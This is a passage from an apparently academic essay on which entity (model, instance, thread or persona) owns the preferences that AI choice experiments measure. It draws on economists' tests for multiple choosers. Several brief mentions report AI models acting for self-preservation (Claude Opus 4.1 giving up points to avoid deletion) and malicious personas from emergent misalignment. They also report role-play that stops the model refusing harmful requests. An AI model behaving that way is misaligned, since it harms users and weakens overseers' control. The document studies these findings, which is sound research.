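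Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network carries forward much more than the words. For every token it processes, it stores *keys*, which work like index entries, and *values*, which hold information. When it processes a later token, it forms *queries*, compares them with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, 8 attention heads at each of 80 layers link the 101st token to each of the 100 earlier positions, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links.

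Some of this information works like an intention. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

Beckmann and Butlin use the same example against threads. A different model can't read the stored keys and values, so it has to process the transcript again and might plan for "habit" instead. They conclude that a change of model probably results in a new mind. When a session only moves to another server, the same weights rebuild almost exactly the same states, and Beckmann and Butlin think one virtual instance can survive the move.

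Birch could use this last point. If the weights can rebuild the stored states from the transcript, then the two links he allowed, the transcript and the weights, already determine those states. Beckmann and Butlin can answer that the states still shape the output while the session runs, as the plan for "rabbit" does, which a written record can't do alone. Their argument shows how a session could hold a stable ranking, but a plan that lasts for one line of verse is little evidence that any session holds a stable ranking of 500 outcomes.

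### Coherence as a criterion

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, a view Beckmann and Butlin call *interpretationism*. The right decision-maker is then whichever entity's behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of desires, as long as we don't divide the system too finely. They take the decision-maker to be an instance rather than the model. They propose that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues whatever goals its prompt contains.

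If the coffee drinker and the tea drinker who share an account each shop only when their own drink is cheaper, an interpretationist may have to say that the account wants as many cups as possible, even though neither drinker does. *Representationalists*, who also look for internal states that function as beliefs and desires, could deny that the account has this desire because nothing inside either drinker corresponds to it.

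Christopher Register asks which AI systems someone could benefit or harm. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his criterion is that an entity needs minimally coherent desires or values to qualify, because otherwise it has no coherent interests to protect. If a batch fails a consistency test, the researcher might therefore have picked the wrong candidate rather than an irrational one.

A researcher risks circular reasoning if she searches for the group of choices that fits together best and then names whatever made them the decision-maker. She can guarantee consistency by making the groups small enough, because a single choice is always consistent. Goldstein and Lederman's rule against dividing too finely helps, but it doesn't specify how fine is too fine. It is safer to fix the candidate decision-maker before collecting the choices.

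Beckmann and Butlin look for coherence in personas. They define a persona more narrowly than most researchers do, as a stable character with its own values and traits that a model can return to. If a model has only a few personas, they could serve as decision-makers. Some evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles. Four directions in Gemma's activations account for 70% of the differences between the roles, compared with eight in Qwen's and 19 in Llama's.

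Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that personas can differ along a small number of directions without having clear boundaries between them. Temperature, for instance, varies along a single line with no natural point at which warm becomes hot. Their argument therefore also requires the model to settle into separate regions and resist leaving them. They see partial evidence for three such regions: the Assistant, an evil persona and perhaps Aura. In the case of the evil persona, models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on extreme sports became malicious along much the same direction.

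In this narrow sense, an assigned role need not be a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which the Assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. Choices made as Joe Biden may be the Assistant's guesses about what Biden would choose. If so, they shouldn't be counted among the Assistant's own preferences. The evil persona Damien Kross is less clear. Like the Biden role, it came from a few lines of instructions, but it also reversed the model's internal scores for harmful and harmless tasks.

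Gilg and colleagues write that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona rather than the model. Attributing preferences to a model-persona requires many separate choices, like those behind each persona's utilities. Attributing them to an instance-persona requires far fewer, all from a single stretch of one session.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the Assistant answers 20 questions, the conversation gradually turns it into Aura, and Aura answers 20 more. In a separate case, two users talk to Aura at the same moment in different sessions, and the two sessions make opposite choices. The candidates disagree about how many decision-makers there are:

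| Candidate | The persona changes halfway | Two sessions of one persona disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One, with conflicting choices | One, with conflicting choices |
| Physical instance | Depends on which machines did the work | Depends on which machines did the work |
| Virtual instance or thread | One, whose preferences changed | Two, with different preferences |
| Instance-persona | Two, one after the other | Two, with different preferences |
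| Model-persona | Two, one after the other | One, with conflicting choices |
| Forward pass | None that lasts | None that lasts |

Defenders of the virtual instance can compare a change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but the standard view is that he was the same person before and after the accident. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Gage kept his body, and that keeping the same body matters for people but much less for software that can move between data centres.

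They consider memory a stronger argument for the virtual instance. Gage remembered his life before the accident. Aura can likewise draw on everything the network stored while the Assistant was speaking, so if Aura is a new decision-maker, it starts with the Assistant's memories.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin showed that these stored states help to maintain a persona. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the Aura persona and shifted the stored keys and values for the model's own replies, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one model, but it suggests that a persona in a long session depends on more than the conversation's text. Pasting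 a summary of the session into a fresh call may therefore not bring the same persona back.

Whichever view of Gage is right, a researcher running a consistency test should split the batch of choices at the point of change, because a single person whose tastes changed halfway can violate GARP as easily as two people can. The views differ over what the split means. If the Assistant declines a task early in the session and Aura later agrees to it, a defender of the virtual instance would say that one individual changed its mind, while a defender of the instance-persona would say that one individual agreed to what another had refused.

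Beckmann and Butlin consider an objection to the view that the preferences would belong to a model-persona. They imagine that one user credibly tells Aura about a recent event and that another user, in a separate session, credibly tells it something incompatible. If Aura were a single mind, it would then believe both. They answer that such a mind has many branches, and that contradictory beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

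This answer works better for beliefs than for preferences. If one session has been told that a charity is a fraud and the other that it saves lives, they can make opposite choices about donating while both wanting to help people. But if two sessions have the same information and one picks soup while the other picks salad, no difference in experience explains the disagreement. A defender of the model-persona has to say that a single chooser is undecided or inconsistent, whereas a defender of the virtual instance can say that two choosers have different tastes. The recorded share of choices for each option is the same on both readings.

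Model-personas fit some intuitions well. Beckmann and Butlin describe a user who becomes attached to Aura, loses the account, and brings out the same character in a new conversation with the same model. It seems natural to say the user has partly got Aura back. The new conversation has none of the old memories, so this judgement rests on character alone.

The choice of candidate can also change what a question means. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system can coherently identify as the instance, the model or the persona. A threat of deletion means something different for each. A virtual instance ends with its session, so deleting the weights afterwards would take nothing from it, but it would end the model. When Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid any risk of deletion, its choices didn't show what it thought it was protecting.

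### One person at work and at home

Someone who still attributes the preferences to the model can point out that people also behave differently in different settings. A nurse may be patient on the ward and short-tempered at home, but she is still one person. Similarly, a model might have one stable rule that takes a context and a set of options and gives a choice, or a probability for each choice. The weights fix that rule and are the same in every session. What Trhlik and colleagues measured in news articles and vlogs would then be parts of a single disposition. Goldstein and Lederman describe an instance in a similar form, with three fixed aims and a space for whatever the prompt adds.

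This reply is correct that different choices in different contexts don't prove that there are several choosers. But it gives up the single ranking that the tests were supposed to find. Instead of one utility u(x) for each option x, the rule needs a number u(x, c) for each option in each context c, and the order of the options may change with c. For most world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefers preventing a death to preventing a change in an AI's values in a news article but not in a school essay, and the rule doesn't specify which it prefers overall. Exchange rates also depend on the context, and the rule doesn't specify an overall rate.

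The rule is also harder to refute. If saving a life in an essay and saving a life in a vlog count as different options, choices from the two contexts can never contradict each other. Someone who treats every question as its own context can explain any set of choices.

Something can also follow a rule without being a single chooser. Ann and Ben's shared form follows one: Ann's tastes apply on the first two lines and Ben's on the third. The rule would predict every form they filled in that way, even though two people were choosing.

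A nurse's memories and decisions, as well as any rule that describes her choices, make her one person at work and at home. She remembers the ward when she is at home, and when her manager offers an extra shift, she has to weigh her patients against her family. Fresh calls to a model share no memories, and a question about which context the model prefers would itself be asked in some context, which could affect the answer.

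The argument that people's choices also vary is more convincing when a single aim explains the differences. A travel agent who picks different rooms for different clients still has a single ranking, which is of how well a room suits the client. A model that tries to suit its readers may also have a single ranking of that kind, in which case the researchers compared the wrong options. To support this explanation, a researcher would have to name the aim in advance and use it to predict choices in contexts she hadn't yet tested.

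Further training might make the model a better candidate for the owner of the preferences. Beckmann and Butlin note that if developers removed every persona except the Assistant, the model-persona and the model would practically coincide, and all of the model's choices would belong in one set. GPT-4o, at least, was not limited to the Assistant persona, since training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to cause emergent misalignment in 2025.

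## Testing for more than one decision-maker

Economists often study purchases made by several people, such as a family sharing one account or 500 households each surveyed for a month. They have therefore looked for ways to tell whether a set of choices reflects one preference ranking or several. Researchers can use some of these methods on language models, but the most useful one assumes that the question doesn't affect which chooser answers it, which may not be true of a model's personas.

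### Two rankings for one diner

A customer orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes produces both choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain both choices with two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The customer might have a good reason to switch, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook steak well.

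K rankings explain a person's choices if the option she picks from each menu is the best one available according to at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues propose looking for the smallest K that explains the choices.

They also prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options. The proof picks an option b that she does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, it uses a ranking with that option first and b second. If she picks some option a other than b, the ranking with a first explains her choice. If she picks b, the menu must be missing some option x, because she doesn't pick b from the full menu. The ranking with x first then explains her choice, because b is second and x is unavailable.

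With three dishes, two rankings can therefore explain any behaviour, including the diner's. The story about frog's legs is persuasive because it gives a simple rule for when each ranking applies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research on such "structured" explanations.

The problem is worse for pairwise choices, the format of most tests on language models. Two rankings can always explain every choice, however many options there are, because either a ranking or its reverse will put the chosen option above the rejected one. Even if every answer about the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* had been picked by coin flip, two decision-makers with opposite rankings would explain them all.

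When a model answers the same question differently across repeated calls, a researcher can attribute the answers to two decision-makers, each with consistent preferences. For example, if the model picks soup over a sandwich in seven calls out of ten, she can assign those seven answers to a decision-maker that prefers soup and the other three to one that prefers sandwiches. But she could have explained any other result the same way, so the answers don't support her explanation. The explanation also doesn't help her predict the eleventh answer, because she has no rule for which decision-maker will give it.

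The smallest K also doesn't tell us the number of decision-makers, because one person's choices can require several rankings to explain. For example, some people always take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy. Kalai and colleagues show that, for a choice among N slices, explaining this habit takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices and nine for 500.

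### Counting types of shopper

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked for the smallest number of types needed to explain real milk purchases. Their main sample covered 500 Danish households and six kinds of milk, with one month of purchases from each household. According to Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, a single utility function left about 179 of the 500 observations unexplained. Two left 79, three left 26, four left 8 and five left none.

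Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, shows that a similar search amounts to colouring a graph. Each observation is a dot, and a line joins any two that directly contradict each other. Joined dots must have different colours. The fewest colours that work is the smallest number of groups the observations can be split into so that no group contains a direct contradiction. The failing batch in the two-budget example has two dots and one line, so it needs two colours.

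Liang objects that looking for the smallest number that explains everything turns every slip into evidence of another type. A person with one ranking who occasionally makes a mistake might seem to need four or five. Liang therefore puts a price on each ranking and chooses the number k that minimises:

k + λ · εₖ

Here εₖ is the number of choices that the best k rankings leave unexplained. An extra ranking is justified only if it explains more than 1/λ additional choices. Liang sets 1/λ to the expected number of errors, using a slightly high estimate of the error rate.

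At an error rate of 5%, a new type in the milk data has to explain more than 25 observations. The second type explains 100 and the third explains 53, but the fourth explains only 18, so the method finds three types. At an error rate of 15% it finds two, and above 20% it finds one. The number of types depends on how careless we think shoppers are, and we can't measure this from the survey because each household appears only once. A researcher with a language model can measure the error rate directly by repeating the same question under the same conditions.

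Liang also shows that choices alone, even without errors, can never single out a particular set of three or more rankings, because a different set always fits just as well. A set of two can be singled out only if each ranking's favourite option comes last in the other. However, Liang assumes that the researcher doesn't know the context in which each choice was made, and a researcher who assigns or measures a model's persona does know it.

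### Selves that decide together

Several choosers could make every choice jointly, like a committee, instead of taking turns. In *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020) prove that choices with no two-step reversals, even if they contain longer cycles, can always be explained by several utility functions, or "selves", inside one person. The selves form coalitions, and the rule for combining them, such as majority voting, prevents any two bundles from each being strictly preferred to the other.

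One of their examples has three goods and three purchases, each costing 22. At the first purchase's prices, the second bundle would have cost 13 and the third 25. At the second purchase's prices, the third bundle would have cost 13 and the first 25. At the third purchase's prices, the first bundle would have cost 13 and the second 25. So the shopper prefers the first bundle to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Together the three purchases violate GARP, although no two of them contradict each other.

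This pattern can't occur with only two goods, because any longer cycle then comes with a two-step reversal. The budget tests on GPT-3.5 used two goods in every domain, so the pattern could not have appeared even if a committee of this kind had made the choices. A test for such a committee needs at least three goods.

Even then, finding the pattern would be weak evidence that the selves exist. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, which studies another broad class of such models, finds that five "reasons" (selves) are generally enough to explain each "mistake" in a person's choices, so a few odd choices are easy to explain by adding selves.

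### An inequality for choosers who take turns

A theory that allows several choosers needs some restriction before any data can count against it. *Random utility* models provide one. In the simplest version, each chooser has a strict ranking and follows it, and the choosers answer in fixed proportions whatever the question is. For any three options, the shares of answers must then satisfy:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

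A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements, because all three together would form a cycle. Each chooser therefore adds at most 2 to the total, so the average across choosers can't be more than 2. Economists and psychologists call this limit the *triangle inequality*.

Three personas that each answer a third of the calls can reach the limit exactly:

| Persona | Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
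|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Share in the batch | | 2/3 for A | 2/3 for B | 2/3 for C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the pooled answers form a cycle even though every persona is consistent.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the same pattern with one person. A student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week, each time letting her choose between two of three places. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. As a result, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Jim doesn't know her reason and starts to doubt that she is rational.

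Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking, but no fixed mixture of rankings could have produced these percentages. He picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time, so the three shares in the inequality are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1 and exceed the limit of 2. A researcher who looked only for cycles among the majorities would have suspected the earlier adviser instead of this one.

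A larger violation is easier to recognise. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A in 80% of calls each, the three rates add up to 2.4, which a fixed mixture of consistent personas could produce only by chance. With ten answers per pair, the three rotated personas would produce a total of 2.4 or more about 8% of the time. With 20 answers per pair, this falls to about 2%.

Satisfying the inequality proves much less. With up to five options, if every triple satisfies it, some mixture of rankings fits the shares exactly; with more options, further conditions apply. But a single noisy chooser may fit them too, as in the 60/40 example. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of human choices that pooled different people's answers. Twelve fell outside the permitted range, four of them significantly, which is about as many as expected by chance if every set came from a mixture of rankings.

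A researcher can learn more by putting all three questions to whichever persona is present and recording the three answers as a set. The overall shares are identical for the rotated personas and for a chooser with no ranking who picks A over B, B over C and C over A with a probability of two-thirds each time. But the rotated personas will never produce a cycle within a set, while the chooser with no ranking will produce a cycle in a third of the sets.

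*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) criticises tests based on shares alone for a related reason. The shares can lead to the wrong conclusion if one answer influences the next or if preferences change during the experiment.

### When the question picks the persona

The inequality assumes that the same mixture applies to every question. Suppose Jim offers his adviser the alumni centre or the library only on Mondays, when she teaches next to the alumni centre. He offers the library or the coffee shop only on Wednesdays, when she teaches next to the library, and the coffee shop or the alumni centre only on Fridays, when she teaches near the coffee shop. She still just walks to the nearer place, but that is now always the first of the two he offers, so the total is 3.

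A language model could behave the same way if each question brings out a different persona, as the topic does with Alice and Bob. A total of 2.4 would then rule out a fixed mixture, but not a group of consistent personas that respond to different questions. It would also fit a single persona with circular preferences, and the shares can't distinguish these two explanations.

The set of available options may have a similar effect. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, describes GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, handling tasks such as screening job applicants. For one applicant, the model chose a phone interview over putting the application on hold. When automatic rejection was added as a third option, it chose to put the application on hold.

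PrefGraph tested each combination of a case and one of five system prompts separately. At a temperature of zero, the model's choices fitted a single strict ranking in 74% to 92% of combinations, depending on the task. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and presented each menu 20 times, the share of combinations that fitted any fixed mixture of rankings was generally 20 to 30 percentage points lower. Only 8–12% of menus produced mixed answers, so the model usually made the same choice each time it saw a given menu, but its choices from different menus still conflicted.

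If personas took turns at a fixed rate, adding an option couldn't make another option more popular, so turn-taking can't explain this result. PrefGraph's explanation is that the model tends to choose the middle option. This is simpler than a different persona appearing when the list grew, and it accounts for this case equally well, so the result doesn't show that a new persona appeared.

To show that a persona changed, a researcher therefore needs evidence about the persona that doesn't come from the choices themselves.

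### A design that can tell the explanations apart

Andrews recommends fixing a role within each batch. A researcher must also compare the personas with each other and check that the intended persona gave the answers. The following design does all three.

1. **Fix the groupings first.** Before collecting any choices, the researcher writes down which answers belong together and what would count as a change of persona. If she also wants to look for unexpected groupings, she can search for them in half of the data and test them on the other half. A split that comes from sorting noise will not predict the new answers.

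2. **Ask the same items within and across personas.** Each persona answers every item at least twice. The repeats measure its error rate, which Liang's method needs, and the comparison between personas then has a standard. The items should include complete triples, so that she can use the triangle inequality, and some close calls. Almost any two choosers will agree on a list of easy questions.

3. **Randomise the order.** This applies to the order of the items and to the order of the two options, separately for each persona. Otherwise, a habit of picking the first option could look like a difference in preferences.

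4. **Use fresh calls as well as continuous sessions.** In sessions, she can ask each question on a discarded copy, as Ding and colleagues did.

5. **Check the persona independently.** She could use the model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did, or questions about its identity and manner. These checks can disagree, so it is safer to use more than one.

6. **Include control sessions.** These have the same length and the same questions but no change of persona.

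When an experiment repeats a question, people may remember their earlier answers. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend separating the repetitions with *decoys*, unrelated choices that make earlier answers harder to remember. If the answers are independent, ten probabilities describe all the pairwise choices among five options. Without independence, a researcher may need 1,023. Decoys are unnecessary when a language model gets each question in a fresh call, because it has no earlier answers to remember.

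Choices can sometimes help with the fifth step. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows how to estimate the shares of different types when the researcher knows only which choices each type could make. For example, vegans don't choose animal products, so only non-vegans could have ordered the steaks on a restaurant bill. If the Assistant had refused a particular harmful request in each of 1,000 earlier calls, acceptances during the test would suggest that another persona was answering. The researcher should leave such items out when she compares the personas, because using them to tell the personas apart guarantees that the personas will disagree on them.

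An experiment on people shows why the controls matter. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without any feedback. The share whose choices fitted a strict ranking nearly doubled between the first round and the last, reaching 57.5%. In a model's session, later answers could differ from earlier ones just because the transcript has grown.

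### A shift that looks like noise

Suppose a researcher has 100 items and a session in which the persona changes halfway. She asks every item twice before the shift and twice after it, using discarded copies. This gives four answers per item, which form six pairs:

| Answers compared | Pairs per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both before the shift | 1 | 95% |
| Both after the shift | 1 | 95% |
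| One before and one after | 4 | 70% |
| All pairs pooled | 6 | 78% |

The pooled figure is (95 + 95 + 4 × 70) / 6, or about 78%. Someone who saw only this figure would probably conclude that one rather noisy chooser had given all the answers. A chooser who goes against her own ranking in 12% of answers would agree with herself about 79% of the time, since two of her answers match if both follow the ranking or both go against it (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79).

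The separate figures don't fit that description. Agreement of 95% within each half corresponds to an error rate of only about 2.6%. Let d be the share of items on which the preferences before and after the shift are opposed. On those items, two answers match only if exactly one of them is an error, which happens 5% of the time. On the other items, they match 95% of the time. So:

0.95 × (1 − d) + 0.05 × d = 0.70

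This gives d ≈ 0.28. The model chooses reliably throughout and reverses its preference on about 28 items, but the pooled analysis makes it look unreliable on every item.

The difference also appears when ignoring when the shift happened. The four answers to each item can be split into two pairs in three ways. If one noisy chooser had given all four, paired answers would agree about 78% of the time under each split. Instead, they agree 95% of the time when the pairs follow the shift and 70% of the time under the other two splits. With 100 items, chance would typically move the 70% by about four percentage points, so it doesn't explain the gap between 70% and 95%. Birnbaum proposes statistics that use random reshuffling in a similar way to check whether answers are independent and preferences steady.

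The standard *true-and-error* models treat a reversal between two answers in the same short session as a mistake, because they assume that a person's true preferences don't change that quickly. In simulations that violated this assumption, *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* found that the models could still distinguish consistent preferences from circular ones. That supports using them to test consistency, but a researcher who wants to count decision-makers needs the reversals that the models treat as mistakes, because a reversal could come from a switch between decision-makers.

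The gap between 95% and 70% doesn't yet show that the persona was responsible. If agreement also falls to 70% in the control sessions, the length of the transcript is a better explanation. If agreement stays at 95% in those sessions and the independent check shows a change halfway through the main session, the persona is the most likely cause. Testing separate personas in fresh calls would strengthen this conclusion if choices reversed on the same 28 items.

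Even in a well-controlled test, a difference between two groups of choices doesn't establish that there are two decision-makers. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues in which the financial decisions of only slightly more than 30% of people fitted a single attitude to risk across six areas, yet each of the others was still one person. The test can show that the two groups of choices need two rankings, but whether to count one decision-maker or two also depends on what the researcher chose as the candidate decision-maker.

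### What each result permits

Agreement between two personas should be judged against how often each persona repeats its own answers. Agreement of 78% is high if each persona repeats its answers 79% of the time, but low if each repeats them 95% of the time. To count as consistent, a persona must give stable answers, and its choices must contain no more cycles than its error rate would produce. The table assumes that the independent check found the intended persona in each group.

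| Within each persona | Across personas | Permitted claim | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Agree | One ranking predicts the choices under all the personas tested, so pooling them is safe for these items | Several decision-makers with the same preferences, or differences on items not tested |
| Consistent | Disagree | Each persona needs its own ranking, and a pooled ranking may describe none of them | One decision-maker whose preferences depend on the context |
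| Inconsistent | Agree | The personas share a pattern that no single ranking explains, such as a preference for the first option | A common ranking hidden by the format of the questions |
| Inconsistent | Disagree | The test found no stable ranking for either persona and gives no basis for counting decision-makers | Further changes of persona within each group that the check missed |
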